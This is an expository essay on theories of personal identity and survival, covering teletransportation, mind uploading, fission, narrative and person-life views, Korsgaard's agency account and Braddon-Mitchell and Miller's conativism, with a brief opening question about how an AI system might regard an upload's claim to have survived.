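# Personal survival and self-conception: theories on which a person's own attitudes help settle whether she survives, and whether AI systems should defer to them

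## What does it mean to ask whether a person survives?

Personal identity over time is the relation that makes someone who exists at one time the same person as someone who exists at another. Philosophers who study it ask what a person can live through and what would end her existence, and they test their answers against cases of brain injury and dementia as well as science fiction. Most are realists, who hold that whether someone survives is a fact about bodies, minds or souls and does not depend on anyone's attitudes or conventions. A smaller group holds that a person's own attitudes, or the practices of the people around her, help settle the matter. The dispute bears on what an AI system should say or do about someone who has become an upload, a computer emulation built from a scan of her brain. Her opinion about whether she survived is at most a clue if the realists are right, but it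 may partly determine whether she did if the others are right.

### Being the same and being alike

The word "same" can refer to two relations: qualitative identity, which is exact similarity, and numerical identity, which is being one and the same thing. Derek Parfit illustrates the difference in *The Unimportance of Identity* (1995) with two white billiard balls, which may be exactly alike but are still two balls. If one is painted red, it is no longer exactly like its earlier self, but it is still numerically the same ball. With numerical identity, if a is b and b is c, then a is c, and one thing can never be two things. Much of the difficulty about survival comes from these rules.

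Everyday talk blurs the distinction. In 1848 an explosion on a Vermont railroad drove a rod through the head of a foreman, Phineas Gage. He recovered, but by the usual account he became so coarse and profane that his friends said he was "no longer Gage". Shoemaker and Tobia retell the story in *Personal Identity* but warn that it may be myth. Taken literally, the remark would mean that Gage died in the blast and someone else took his place. His friends meant that his character had changed, which could be true only if he had survived.

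In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Identity*, Eric Olson calls the two questions the characterization question and the persistence question. The first is which properties define someone as the sort of person she is, and the second is what it takes for her to continue existing. Her own attitudes clearly bear on characterization, since the properties that define her in this sense are those she feels a special attachment to. Someone convinced that she is Napoleon might define herself chiefly as an emperor, even though she has never been one. Philosophers disagree about whether a person's attitudes also help settle whether she persists.

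Olson also distinguishes persistence from the evidence for it. Matching fingerprints may rightly convince a court that the accused is the burglar, but they aren't what makes him the same person as the burglar, since he could survive without any fingers.

### Three realist answers

On the psychological view, which descends from John Locke, a person's survival depends on the continuation of her mental life. Locke's readers usually take him to mean memory. Thomas Reid objected that a general may remember his exploits as an officer, and the officer may have remembered stealing apples as a boy, while the general has forgotten the apples. The general would then be the officer, and the officer the boy, but the general would not be the boy, which is impossible. Later versions avoid this problem by using chains of psychological links. David Shoemaker's *Personal Identity and Ethics* (2005), in the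 Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, states that X at one time is the same person as Y at another if and only if X is uniquely psychologically continuous with Y. Psychological continuity means overlapping chains of strong connectedness, and strong connectedness means many direct links, such as memories, intentions carried out in action, lasting beliefs and desires, and similarity of character.

On the biological view, or animalism, a person is a living organism and persists exactly as long as that organism does, with or without a mind. Its defenders point out that when a person sits thinking in a chair, an animal seems to be sitting there thinking the same thoughts, so if she is not that animal, there are two thinkers in the chair. The transplant case is a difficulty for this view. If surgeons moved her cerebrum into another body, and her memories and character went with it, the view implies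 that she would stay behind without her cerebrum.

The third answer is that survival consists in some further fact beyond bodily and mental continuity, most often the presence of the same soul. On this view, such continuity is good evidence that a person has survived but doesn't guarantee it. Shoemaker and Tobia point out that a philosopher can accept a further fact without believing in souls. A difficulty with the soul version is that nobody could trace a soul from one day to the next.

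### Four test cases

In Parfit's teletransportation case, a machine on Earth records the exact state of every cell in a traveller's body while destroying the body, and a machine on Mars uses the record to build a perfect copy from new matter. Destructive uploading is similar, except that the copy runs on a computer. In one method David Chalmers describes in *Mind Uploading* (2014), technicians freeze a brain, record its neurons and their connections layer by layer, and load the result into a simulation. In nondestructive uploading, the scan does no damage, so the upload and the original exist side by side. In the last kind of case, new parts gradually replace a person's old ones, or her character changes deeply, without any copy being made. Uploading remains hypothetical. Even a Stanford project to build a digital twin of the human brain still has five years of data collection ahead and faces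 doubts about its feasibility, according to The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026).

| Case | Psychological view | Biological view | Soul or other further fact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teletransportation | She survives if a scan and a signal can carry a mental life | She dies | She survives only if the soul goes along |
| Destructive upload | The same, provided that the upload is conscious | She dies | She survives only if the soul goes along |
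| Upload while the original lives | The original, neither or both, depending on how the view handles branching | The original is her | She is wherever the soul is, presumably in the original |
| Gradual replacement | She survives | She survives while the organism does | She survives if the soul stays |
| Deep change of character | She survives if enough mental links remain | She survives | She survives if the soul stays |

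The psychological column has many conditions because supporters of the view disagree about what may cause the later mental states. Sydney Shoemaker accepts that copying one brain's states into another could move a person, but Peter Unger denies it. On the version Parfit works with, continuity must have its normal cause, the survival of enough of the brain, so the man on Mars is only a replica. Professional philosophers have split fairly evenly over whether the traveller survives.

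Uploading also raises the question of whether the upload would be conscious, since a mindless simulation could hardly be a person. Chalmers argues that a perfect functional copy of a brain would very probably be conscious, but says this leaves open whether the copy would be the same person. A molecule-for-molecule twin of Chalmers would have all of his conscious states, but Chalmers would still die if someone killed him and spared the twin. Walker (2011), in *Personal Identity and Uploading*, argues that uploading raises no harder problem of identity than older thought experiments about moving a person between bodies.

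Goldwater (2021), in *Uploads, Faxes, and You*, thinks it does. A fax machine sends the information on a page and leaves the paper where it was. By the same reasoning, technicians could upload a person only if she were information, as a novel is, and then every copy would have an equal claim to be her. The standard theories, including Locke's, treat a mind as a particular thing, more like a painting than a novel, so Goldwater concludes that none of them allows survival by upload. A psychological theorist can reply that a person is a particular thing whose matter can change completely as long as her mental life continues in a single line. But that reply depends heavily on there being a single line, which the third case lacks.

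Suppose that a harmless scan of Dave's brain yields an upload. Chalmers calls the man who leaves the clinic BioDave and the upload DigiDave. If BioDave is Dave and DigiDave is a copy, as seems natural, it is unclear why DigiDave would be Dave had the scan destroyed the brain. One answer is that a person survives as whichever later being is most closely related to her, so DigiDave is Dave only if there is no BioDave. But then whether DigiDave is Dave depends on what happened to someone else. The uniqueness clause in the psychological definition has a worse result if copying counts as continuity. Dave then has two successors, so neither is Dave, and a harmless scan has ended his existence.

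Gradual replacement supports the opposite conclusion, that a person can survive uploading. If a silicon circuit replaces 1 per cent of Dave's brain each month for a hundred months, and each circuit does exactly what the lost tissue did, it is hard to believe that any single month kills him. If Dave after each month is the same person as Dave the month before, then the fully artificial Dave is the original Dave, because if a is b and b is c, then a is c. Speeding up the process to hours, then minutes, then an instant turns it into destructive uploading. Chalmers finds both lines of argument suggestive but notes that they cannot both be sound. He is reasonably confident that gradual uploading preserves a person and unsure whether instant uploading does.

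An animalist can say that the person stops existing somewhere in the series, since an organism that keeps losing its living parts eventually stops being an organism, but it is hard to say in which month this happens. The psychological view faces the same difficulty when character changes. Parfit imagines a range of operations. At one end surgeons replace nothing, and at the other they destroy his whole body and build a replica of Greta Garbo. In between, the resulting person is less and less like him. Either there is a sharp border, where replacing a few more cells means that he dies instead of surviving, or in some cases it is neither true nor false that he survives. A believer in souls can accept a sharp border, although nobody could ever find it.

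### Fission and person-stages

Fission occurs when one person has two or more equally good successors. The standard example starts from the fact that people have survived losing half their brain. Suppose that surgeons put each half of a woman's brain into a different empty skull, and both recipients wake with her memories and character. If only one half had survived, the psychological view would count its recipient as her. But the recipients are two people, so they cannot both be her, and nothing favours one over the other. Many psychological theorists conclude that she is neither and has ceased to exist, which implies that she would have fared better if the surgeons had destroyed one half.

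Some philosophers avoid this result by rethinking what a person is, starting from person-stages. A person-stage is a person as she is at one moment or over a short period, described without assuming which later stages are hers. *Worms, Stages, and Sometimes Neither* (2025) illustrates the two ways to get from stages to persons with the example of Tia, a woman about to undergo something drastic such as brainwashing or teleportation.

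On the first picture, Tia is a whole that extends through time and has stages as parts, much as a football match has two halves. She survives the brainwashing if the whole that includes her present stage also has stages afterwards. David Lewis used this picture to explain fission. On his account, the two people who leave the operating theatre existed all along and shared their earlier stages, as two roads may share a stretch before they fork. In *All the World's a Stage*, Theodore Sider (1996) objects that a patient alone in the waiting room would then already be two people. Lewis can answer that we count the two as one because they share a stage at the time, but Sider replies that counting means counting distinct things.

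Sider prefers the second picture, on which Tia simply is her present stage. To avoid the apparent implication that no one lasts longer than an instant, he treats claims about her future as claims about later stages that stand in the right relation to her, called her counterparts. "Tia will be on Mars" is true if one of those counterparts is on Mars. When Ted divides into Fred and Ed, it is true that he will be Fred and true that he will be Ed, but it does not follow that he will be both, since no single later stage is both. The picture gives wrong answers when we count people over long periods. If people are stages, "Fewer than two trillion people have set foot in North America" is false, because each visitor would count as an enormous number of people. Sider has conceded this point.

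Neither picture settles which stages go together. Sider allows that the relation linking them could be memory, bodily continuity or something that has no further explanation. On either picture, Tia's present stage is also part of a great many longer things, such as one limited by mental continuity and another limited by the life of an organism. When she says "I", she may not be referring to just one of them. Some of the theories that give attitudes a role start from these open questions and add what she cares about to the candidates for the linking relation.

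### Parfit on what matters

Parfit also uses fission to argue that identity is not what matters in survival. If half of his brain survives in a new body, he survives, and his relation to that later person contains everything that matters. That relation is unchanged if the other half survives as well, so he has lost nothing that matters, even though he can no longer say that either person is him. He thinks that what matters is mostly psychological continuity and connectedness. He also argues more generally that identity just consists in certain other facts, and that only those facts can be important in themselves. Mark Johnston replies that these smaller facts can matter because together they amount to someone's being alive. Theories that tie survival to attitudes either reject Parfit's claim or modify it, because if a person's concern for a successor helps to make that successor her, identity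 and concern are harder to separate.

### Agreeing on every fact

Suppose technicians upload Dave, destroying his brain in the process. His two sisters read the complete record. They agree about what happened to every neuron and which memories and habits carried over, and they agree that the upload is conscious. But they disagree about whether Dave survived, so one welcomes the upload home as her brother while the other plans a funeral.

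More data will not help the sisters, because they already agree about all of it. Asking the upload will not help either, because, as Parfit observes of replicas in general, he would be inclined to believe he was Dave whether or not he was. A realist will say that one sister is mistaken, perhaps about souls or about which kind of continuity survival consists in. Parfit thinks they could be mistaken only about words. Someone who knows that several trees stand together on a hill learns nothing more about the hill from hearing that they form a copse. On his view, the sisters would likewise learn nothing more about what happened to Dave from hearing that he survived. If a court had to rule on Dave's estate, it would have to decide whether to count the upload as Dave, since there would be no hidden fact to discover.

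Parfit admits that this is hard to believe when the case is one's own. Someone who knows exactly which of her cells the surgeons will replace can still ask whether she is about to die, and that seems like a real question. The sisters' quarrel doesn't feel like one over vocabulary either. The remaining possibility is conventionalism, the view that the record settles the question only in combination with somebody's attitudes, whether Dave's or his sisters'.

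## Can a life story or a plan of action make someone one person over time?

Dave's own attitudes could bear on his survival through the story he tells about his life. They could also do so through his plans, since it is hard to carry out a plan without thinking of whoever will finish it as oneself. Philosophers have built theories on both ideas. These theories explain a good deal about why people care about their pasts and futures, but it is less clear that Dave's sisters could use them to determine whether he is alive.

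### A story of one's own

An amnesiac who asks "Who am I?" wants to know which past is hers, while a confused adolescent who asks it is raising the characterization question, which is about what makes her the person she is. Marya Schechtman argues in *The Constitution of Selves* (1996) that analytic philosophers have concentrated on the amnesiac's question and neglected the adolescent's, even though much of what people expect a theory of identity to explain belongs to characterization. Metapsychology's review of the book gives the example of blame. Philosophers usually assume that it is fair to blame someone for an act only if she is numerically the same person as whoever did it. Schechtman holds that blame depends instead on whether the act is hers in the sense relevant to characterization.

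Schechtman's answer to the characterization question is the narrative self-constitution view, on which a person makes herself who she is by treating the events of her life as parts of one continuing story. A person need not write the story down or even think about it. In *Moral Selves, Basic Persons, and Selfhood as a Narrative*, an interview with the Finnish philosophy magazine *niin & näin*, Schechtman uses herself as the example. As she writes her answers to the interviewer, she has a background sense of being a philosopher at a certain stage of her career, doing something that may have consequences for her, and this sense is part of what writing them is like.

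Schechtman does not define narrative precisely, but she names three important features. Each event gets its meaning from its place in the whole. Some events matter much more than others, and it may take years to find out which, as when a stop for coffee leads to meeting a life partner. Following a story also means taking several points of view at once, which in a life are those of one's past, present and future selves. Psychological continuity lacks this structure. Every memory or lasting belief counts in the same way, and a chain of these connections could go on forever without a beginning, middle or end. Parfit concluded that no theory of identity could justify people's special concern for their own futures. Schechtman thinks narrative can do better, because someone who already sees the present partly from her future self's point of view has a connection to that self that similarity alone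 would not give her.

She also places two limits on which stories count, and *Narrative Integration, Fragmented Selves, and Autonomy* (Mackenzie and Poltera 2010) examines both. One, the articulation constraint, requires a person to be able to explain, at least on particular points, why she acts, believes and feels as she does. Schechtman's example is a man whose behaviour shows a hostility to his brother that he does not notice. On her account, the hostility is part of his story, but because he could not put it into words, it is less fully his than the parts he could. Mackenzie and Poltera object that this confuses who he is with how far he governs himself, since the hostility may be central to his identity whether or not he knows about it.

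Under the reality constraint, a person's story must fit the facts, and she must revise it when evidence contradicts it. Mackenzie and Poltera apply this to Elyn Saks, a law professor who wrote a memoir of her schizophrenia. In one recurring delusion, Saks believed that she had killed thousands of people with her thoughts. If a theory accepted every sincere story, Saks would be a mass murderer under it. The reality constraint excludes her story because nobody died. Mackenzie and Poltera agree, but they add that her story should include the fact that she has such delusions. Saks formed an accurate picture of herself only when she accepted the illness as part of who she is.

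The constraint works in this case without any theory of survival, because knowing that there were no victims is enough, but other delusions are harder to exclude.

### Shakespeare and the missing infancy

Suppose a woman sincerely believes she is Shakespeare reincarnated. She has absorbed so much history that she seems to remember acting at the Globe, and she can explain how those years shaped her present character. Olson and Witt (2019), in *Narrative and persistence*, use this case against narrative answers to the persistence question. If she is whichever past being her story identifies her with, then she is Shakespeare. The reality constraint excludes her story only if people cannot come back after death. But whether they can depends on what people can survive, which the theory was supposed to explain.

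It is unclear whether Schechtman meant to answer this question, since she describes her main subject as characterization. But she also writes that forming such a narrative "creates a single, temporally extended subject of experience", and she presents her view as a rival to the psychological and biological views. Olson and Witt point out that a theory of characterization would be compatible with both, so hers can be a rival only if it is about persistence.

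A narrativist can also exclude Shakespeare by requiring that the story rest on genuine memories. The poet's experiences did not cause the woman's impressions of them, and we can establish that without first deciding whether she is Shakespeare. Olson and Witt think this requirement creates worse problems. Few children can tell a connected story about themselves before the age of four, and few adults remember anything from before two. If someone existed only as far back as her story goes, then she was never a baby, and a child who dies at eighteen months is not someone who would have grown up. A prisoner could escape torture by suppressing her story while the torture lasts, perhaps through hypnosis, and a new conscious being with all her memories would suffer in her place. Stories also change. Suppose a boy named Sigmund first tells his story in 1860, starting from 1859, and as an adult extends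 it back to 1858. The view then implies that he began to exist in both 1859 and 1858.

Olson and Witt also object that later storytelling would bring about earlier existence, which is backwards causation. This is the weakest of their objections. When a politician wins an election, it becomes true that a certain baby was a future president, but the election doesn't cause anything in the past. If people are made up of person-stages, a narrativist can similarly reply that the toddler's stages existed whatever anyone said later, and that the later story only helps settle whether they belong to the same person as the later stages. Olson and Witt set this combination of views aside, noting that it turns questions about persistence into questions about which whole a name or pronoun refers to. But the combination doesn't solve the case of Sigmund, whose two stories pick out two different wholes,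 or explain why stories should determine which stages make up a person.

Narrativists can weaken their view and say that a story is sufficient for survival but not necessary. A baby would then survive in some other way, perhaps by being the same organism, until she has a story. Olson and Witt ask why, if another kind of continuity accounts for a person's survival during infancy and dementia, it does not also account for it in the years between. Narrativists have no good answer to this, and they also face the worry that a storyteller must exist before her story can.

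### People who do not live in stories

Galen Strawson (2004), in *Against Narrativity*, denies that people normally experience their lives as stories, or that they ought to. He distinguishes Diachronic people, who naturally feel that the self they now are was there in the distant past and will be there in the distant future, from Episodic people, who do not. Strawson is fairly Episodic himself. He remembers falling out of a boat, with the water rushing up toward him. He knows that this happened to the human being he is, but he has no sense that it happened to the self now remembering it. He concludes that, on the strong form of Schechtman's view, he is "not really a person".

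As Mackenzie and Poltera report, Schechtman replied in 2007 by distinguishing the requirements for being one person from those for being one self. To be a person, someone must recognize that she continues over time and that her past affects her present rights and responsibilities, but she need not feel close to that past. To be one self, she must also identify emotionally with her earlier experiences. A person may therefore have several selves in succession. Strawson can qualify as a person because he accepts that he is responsible for what he did years ago.

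Mackenzie and Poltera go further and argue that a truly Episodic life would be a disaster. During her psychotic episodes, Saks could not connect one moment with the next, and she suffered terribly. But she was also hallucinating and could not tell delusion from reality, so her suffering does not show that the lack of a narrative caused it. Strawson, who makes plans and values his friends, is a fairer test of his own claim. Mackenzie and Poltera reply that he can do these things only because his experience has some structure over time. They are probably right. If "narrative" means only an implicit grasp of one's past and future, Strawson has a narrative and his objection fails. But a psychological theorist could accept nearly all of a narrative view defined that way, so the view loses much of what made it distinctive.

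Some narrativists argue that agents need stories because agents act for reasons, and reasons make sense only as parts of a story. Beck (2013), in *The Misunderstandings of the Self-Understanding View*, replies that people often act without reasons. In an experiment he cites, people compared identical items and overwhelmingly preferred those in certain positions, but insisted they were judging quality. They were still agents and still the same people when they did this. Beck thinks being an agent requires only that someone sometimes has relevant beliefs or desires and can deliberate about what to do.

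If Strawson is right that he has no story of his life, then a person can persist without a story in any demanding sense, even if having one adds something to a life.

### From a told story to a shared life

Schechtman's own view was changing, and by 2004 she was treating survival as a matter of whether a person's life goes on. Beck, in *Going Narrative* (2008), discusses her use of a case of Parfit's, in which a young Russian socialist fears that inheriting land will corrupt him and asks his wife to regard the corrupted man as someone else. Schechtman thinks he would survive a change of mind if he could still feel the force of his old ideals, which she calls having empathic access to them. Beck replies that people can lose sympathy with their past selves and still be closely connected to them. He cringes at what he did at sixteen, and he argues that he would not cringe if that connection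 were gone.

In *Staying Alive* (2014) Schechtman gave up the idea that a person needs a story of her own to persist. She explains in the niin & näin interview that an argument from Eric Olson and others persuaded her. If a person is a being with reason and self-awareness, as Locke thought, then "person" works like "homeowner". Someone can become a homeowner and later stop being one, but no new being comes into existence when she buys the house. Likewise, a baby who learns to reason gains an ability, and an old man who loses his reason to dementia still exists. Olson infers that we are organisms. Schechtman accepts that we are not most fundamentally Lockean persons, but she thinks we are social and psychological beings as much as biological ones. She now distinguishes the moral self, who needs a self-narrative, from the basic person, who does not.

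Bělohrad (2014) describes the resulting theory in *On Schechtman's Person Life View*. A basic person is whoever leads a person life, which has three strands: the development of a body and mind from infancy to old age, dealings with other people, and the customs and institutions that give people a place, such as families, schools and laws. No single strand is necessary or sufficient. Parents talk and sing to a baby as someone at the start of a life, so she has a place among persons long before she can tell a story, and a man with dementia keeps his place. This answers the objection about infancy. It also makes survival depend much less on the individual's own attitudes, and philosophers often group the view with public conventionalism.

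When surgeons transplant a brain and the old body dies, Schechtman says that the person moves to the new body, because everyone's dealings with her naturally move there too. If the old body survives, or if the person divides, the answer depends on how other people and institutions come to treat the results. Bělohrad finds this hard to accept. A patient facing such an operation wants to know whether to fear the pain afterwards, and the answer could depend on whether other people will come to see whoever wakes up as her. Schechtman insists in the niin & näin interview that others cannot make a story about her true just by telling it. That is convincing in ordinary life, where body, mind and social ties stay together and anyone who denied that she is the same person as last year would be ignoring plain facts. But in the patient's case they no longer stay together, and only the way others treat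 the results is left to settle the question.

On this view, it is also hard to tell when a life ends. Schechtman counts a patient in a persistent vegetative state as a person partly because relatives visit her, talk to her and mark anniversaries. Bělohrad points out that families also wash and dress the dead, visit their graves and tell them the family news. Yet hardly anyone thinks these practices keep a person in existence after she is cremated, or that she gradually stops existing as her friends forget her.

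He also doubts that the theory concerns numerical identity. Schechtman holds that, strictly speaking, only particles in various arrangements exist, and that persons are objects of the everyday world, which people divide up according to their interests. If practices define persons, their identity will unsurprisingly fit those practices.

### The best story, whoever tells it

In *Narrative and Personal Identity*, Mark Schroeder (2022) proposes that a person is the protagonist of the best story of her life, whether or not anyone ever tells it. He compares this to Eagle Rock, a landmark near his home in Los Angeles, which looked like an eagle before anyone saw it. He does not rely on the stories people actually tell because both individuals and communities make mistakes, and people who revise their own stories admit that they were wrong before. On this view, a person's beliefs about herself can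 be good evidence of who she is, but they do not settle who she is.

Schroeder reaches this view by thinking about character. A willing addict's drug-taking seems to be his own in a way that a struggling addict's does not. But suppose the willing addict fought the habit until last week, and that after his friends intervene he recovers and makes a career of helping others quit. In that life, he was not himself during the willing period, because of his addiction. So whether an act is truly his depends on the rest of his life. Schroeder then argues that a person extends through qualities as well as through time and space, so whatever settles which qualities are hers should also settle when and where she exists.

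That last step is the doubtful one, and Schroeder offers two versions of it. On the book model, some other test first fixes where a life begins and ends, and interpretation starts from there, as a critic starts from the printed text. This adds little to the debate about survival. On the more ambitious Eagle Rock theory, the best interpretation fixes the boundaries too. Schroeder admits that he has not fully defended this, and appeals to how readers of science fiction work out who has survived teleportation in a given story. But an author can write two stories about the same machine, one in which the traveller survives and one in which he dies. Readers can follow either, so their skill does not show which would be true of a real traveller.

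In her reply, *Space, Time, and Quality* (2022), Schechtman welcomes much of the account but argues that it gives agency too large a role and that its conception of the body leaves too much out.

### Having to act as one

Christine Korsgaard deliberately makes agency central in *Personal Identity and the Unity of Agency* (1989). She grants Parfit, for the sake of argument, that no deep fact makes her identical to the person who will have her body next year, but argues that she still has practical reasons to regard that person as the same agent.

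She begins with unity at a single moment. Surgeons have cut the nerves joining the two halves of the brain in some patients, and in certain conditions the halves then work separately. One such man tried to hug his wife with one arm and push her away with the other. Two halves that disagree will get nothing done, because they share one body. Anyone who acts must therefore resolve their inner conflicts somehow. And when people deliberate, they have to think of themselves as choosing among their desires, since otherwise they would just wait to see which desire won.

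Most of what people care about, such as a career or a friendship, also takes time. If a series of agents occupied one body, each would need the others' cooperation to have any kind of life. Korsgaard thinks even this makes the momentary agent too independent, since someone carrying out a plan already identifies with the person who will finish it. She writes, "You are one continuing person because you have one life to lead," which reverses the usual view that people lead one life because they are one person. She compares a person to a state, which citizens form by adopting a way of making decisions together. The state's unity is real and important, although it doesn't depend on any deeper object.

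On this view, a woman who takes medication to overcome her cowardice because she sincerely wants to be brave may remain the same person however different she becomes. If someone else alters her by force, the continuity that matters may be lost. Korsgaard leaves open what to say about changes that follow tragedy or trauma.

The argument is persuasive about deliberation, but less so about survival. Planning may require a person to assume that she will be there to finish, but that doesn't make the assumption true, and Korsgaard does not claim that it does. Plans can also outlast people. A mason who begins a cathedral relies on others to complete it after his death, but he does not survive as them. Korsgaard can answer that he and they have different bodies and lead different lives, but then identity depends partly on the body. She accepts this, calling her test of identity a physical one that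 holds only given present technology.

### Dave's upload

Suppose Dave, a novelist, chooses a destructive upload halfway through writing a book. The upload is conscious, remembers signing the consent form and finishes the novel.

Korsgaard discusses Thomas Nagel's series-persons, who are copied into new matter every year after they turn thirty and so never age. She counts such a series as one person because it can carry out plans and keep up relationships. By that standard Dave and his upload are one agent, and Dave can plan the last chapter as his own work. The argument would apply less easily if the scan left him alive, since copies that exist side by side need not lead a common life. Dave may still want to know whether he will experience anything after the scan. Korsgaard anticipates this objection and replies that the unity of consciousness is itself only the coordination of mental activities,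 which would leave Dave nothing further to ask. A reader who rejects that reply will think she has given him a reason to plan for the upload's future without showing that he will live to see it.

On Schechtman's 1996 view, the upload has a story that runs from Dave's childhood to the finished novel, makes sense of his choices and agrees with the public record. This is good evidence about character. The upload has Dave's commitments, and perhaps his obligations. But the reality constraint cannot settle the claim "I survived the scan". It can exclude a false date for the scan, but the sisters dispute whether anyone could survive it. Requiring genuine memories does not help, because they can also dispute whether a scan passes memories on or only copies them. If Dave and the upload were both as Episodic as Strawson, the upload might not feel that it had signed the form, though it would be odd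 if Dave's survival depended on that feeling. Olson and Witt could grant that the upload is just like Dave in character and still hold that Dave is dead.

Schroeder's book model also covers only character, since it needs some other test to determine whether the upload belongs to the same life. The Eagle Rock theory should determine whether someone survives, but there are two good stories to tell about the upload. In one, a single hero passes from flesh to silicon and finishes his book. In the other, a novelist dies and an heir with his memories completes his work. Schroeder says he still needs to give a fuller account of what makes an interpretation best, and without one the theory doesn't determine which story is the better interpretation.

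We can use the Person Life View to judge whether Dave survived, though only in Schechtman's everyday sense of survival. His biological development has stopped, his mental life appears to have continued, and the rest depends on how other people treat the upload. If his publisher pays it, the courts let it keep his flat and his friends go on quarrelling with it, then Dave's life has probably continued. If everyone treats it as software he left behind, his life probably hasn't continued. His sisters' treatment of the upload counts too, so the sister who plans a funeral may be helping to make it true that he died.

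## Can what people care about decide which changes they survive?

On Schechtman's Person Life View, Dave's own feelings about his upload count for little if everyone else treats it as him. Other philosophers think such feelings are central to whether a person survives. If they are right, a woman who steps into a teletransporter looking forward to a holiday on Mars may survive, while a man who steps in dreading his death may die, even though the machine does the same thing to both.

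### From Nozick to conativism

In *Philosophical Explanations* (1981), Robert Nozick defended the view that a person survives as her closest successor, if it is close enough, and he thought people could differ in how they measure closeness. *Realism About Personal Identity Over Time* (Merricks, 2001) quotes his remark that people's identity through time is "partially determined by their own conception of themselves". So if Dave thinks of himself as a mind, the upload might be close enough to be him, and if he thinks of himself as a body, it might not. But Nozick did not mean that people can decide the matter as they like. *Relativism and Persistence* (Olson, 1997) cites another passage, in which Nozick allows that we might simply decide which ship is the original but says we are unwilling to treat our own survival that way.

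In 1989 Mark Johnston turned from how people conceive of themselves to which future they are concerned about. As Merricks explains the view, a later person is you if he is a reasonable object of your concern for your own future, and that concern could reasonably have had a different object. Johnston did not think this left survival open in general, because a human person is normally constituted by a living body. In *Surviving Death* (2010) he went further and called persons "protean", meaning that someone's deepest attitudes towards the future determine which later bodies will be hers. He offered this as a worldly substitute for the Christian hope of resurrection, a way of living on in "the onward rush of humankind". He has since changed his mind, and in *Surviving Death, Again* (2024) he argues that people are embodied wills, and that whether such a will persists is a further fact beyond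 bodily and mental continuity.

*Deciphering Person-identity Conventionalism* (Miller 2009) explains a distinction that David Braddon-Mitchell and Caroline West drew in 2001 between the personal-identity role and its realiser. The role consists of the practices in which people treat someone as the same person over time, such as anticipating pain, holding one another responsible and keeping property. The realiser is the relation these practices follow, which might be bodily or psychological continuity. Two societies can have different realisers and still be talking about personal identity, much as two clubs can have different treasurers and mean the same thing by "treasurer".

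Braddon-Mitchell then developed two theories with Kristie Miller. The later one, conativism, is named after "conation", a philosopher's word for wanting and caring as opposed to believing.

### The conativist analysis

Martha is having dental surgery tomorrow, and she dreads it. In *Conativism about Personal Identity*, Braddon-Mitchell and Miller (2020) hold that the woman in the chair will be Martha partly because Martha now dreads what that woman will feel. Most people would say the reverse, that Martha dreads the surgery because she will be the one in the chair.

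To find out what Martha can survive, we start with her present person-stage and list its relations to earlier and later stages. Some of those stages belong to the same living body, some are psychologically continuous with her, and some merely resemble her. These relations hold whatever anyone wants. We then ask whose future experiences Martha anticipates and which past stages she regards as her origin. Finally, we look for the relation a stage must bear to her for her to have these self-directed attitudes towards it. That is the same-person relation for Martha, and she survives an event if this relation links her to some stage afterwards.

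Put formally, for two person-stages a and b, b is the same person as a, relative to a, if and only if there is a relation R such that:

1. R holds between a and b;
2. a wants R to hold, or has other self-directed attitudes that follow R; and
3. having such attitudes towards R is compatible with ideal rationality and knowledge of the relevant facts.

The third condition excludes absurd cases. Without it, a man who somehow looked forward to being a dustbin might survive as one. Braddon-Mitchell and Miller argue that someone can rationally anticipate being a thing only if being that thing feels like something, so a man who understood dustbins and consciousness could not anticipate being a dustbin. But they don't expect reflection to bring everyone to the same answer, because they follow David Hume in thinking that people's most basic desires are neither rational nor irrational. Two people who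 make no mistakes may therefore still care about different relations.

The second condition requires the right kind of caring. A man may care as much about his girlfriend's future as about his own without becoming her, because he does not anticipate having her experiences. The definition therefore depends heavily on anticipation. If anticipation meant expecting that an experience will be one's own, the definition would assume what it is supposed to explain. Braddon-Mitchell and Miller instead treat it as a basic way of thinking, feeling and imagining that cannot be analysed further.

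This relation differs from numerical identity in two ways. First, identity is symmetric, but this relation need not be. If a cares about psychological continuity and b cares about bodily continuity, then b can be the same person as a relative to a, even though a is not the same person as b relative to b. Second, the relation comes in degrees, since people can care about a connection more or less, and the connection itself can be stronger or weaker. There would be a sharp cut-off only if people cared about one, for instance by caring fully about anyone who kept at least half their memories and not at all about anyone who kept fewer. For these reasons, Braddon-Mitchell and Miller prefer to treat the relation as a link between the stages of a person rather than as identity.

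They regard the degrees as an advantage, because people often feel that a relative with advanced dementia is the same person and yet not entirely the same. The degrees fit that feeling well, but fit less well with the question a patient asks before a risky operation. She wants to know whether she will wake up, and "to some degree" does not seem to be a possible answer.

### Martha and Phyllida

Martha believes she would survive teletransportation. Phyllida is a somatophile, someone whose concern for her future follows her body, and she believes the machine would kill her. Like Dave's sisters, they agree about every physical and psychological fact. They also agree that souls don't exist and that "survival" means the same thing in English, so a dispute over souls or the word's meaning can't explain why they keep arguing.

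By this definition, Martha survives because her anticipation follows psychological continuity, which links her to the woman on Mars. Phyllida dies because her anticipation follows bodily continuity, which links her to nobody after the scan. Each is right about herself, and Braddon-Mitchell and Miller point out that the two are not strictly disagreeing, just as two people don't disagree when one says "I'm hungry" and the other says "I'm not". Martha and Phyllida would disagree only if Martha insisted that Phyllida would survive too, which would raise the further question of whose attitudes should count.

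Disputes like this are one of the two main motivations for conativism. If neither woman has anything left to discover, the difference seems to lie in what they care about. A realist will reply, as with Dave's sisters, that one of them is wrong about what survival consists in. Braddon-Mitchell and Miller find it hard to see what could make her wrong, but philosophers argue for decades about many questions that have answers. So the case illustrates conativism well but would not persuade a realist.

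The other motivation for conativism is that survival should be something we care about. Suppose the biological view is true and Martha falls into a permanent coma. She survives, but with nothing she wanted from survival, so it is unclear why surviving should matter to her. Conativism rules out such cases, since a relation counts as survival only if she cares about it.

The theory guarantees only that Martha's survival will match the concerns she would have after ideal reflection. Because of the rationality condition, she can still care about a future that isn't hers, like the man who looks forward to being a dustbin. The theory also has trouble with people who care too little. A severely depressed woman may neither look forward to next week nor dread it. If she has no relevant attitudes, a strict conativist must say there is no fact about whether she will be alive on Monday. Braddon-Mitchell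 and Miller suggest that the attitudes she would have after reflection could count instead of her actual ones, but add that those reflective attitudes depend partly on the attitudes she starts with.

People also ask whether they are right to care as they do. Braddon-Mitchell and Miller imagine a philosophy student whose concerns change with each lecture. She fears the teletransporter after an eloquent defence of bodily continuity, and is ready to use it after an equally eloquent defence of psychological continuity. She thinks she is trying to find out which futures she ought to care about, and she would not accept that the futures she cares about are hers by definition. Braddon-Mitchell and Miller concede that conativism may not describe her concept, but may instead be the best replacement for it once she learns that nothing in the world determines which futures she ought to care about. This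 concedes a lot, because a realist can then accept that conativism is a sensible policy for people who have given up on realism, while denying that anyone has a reason to give it up.

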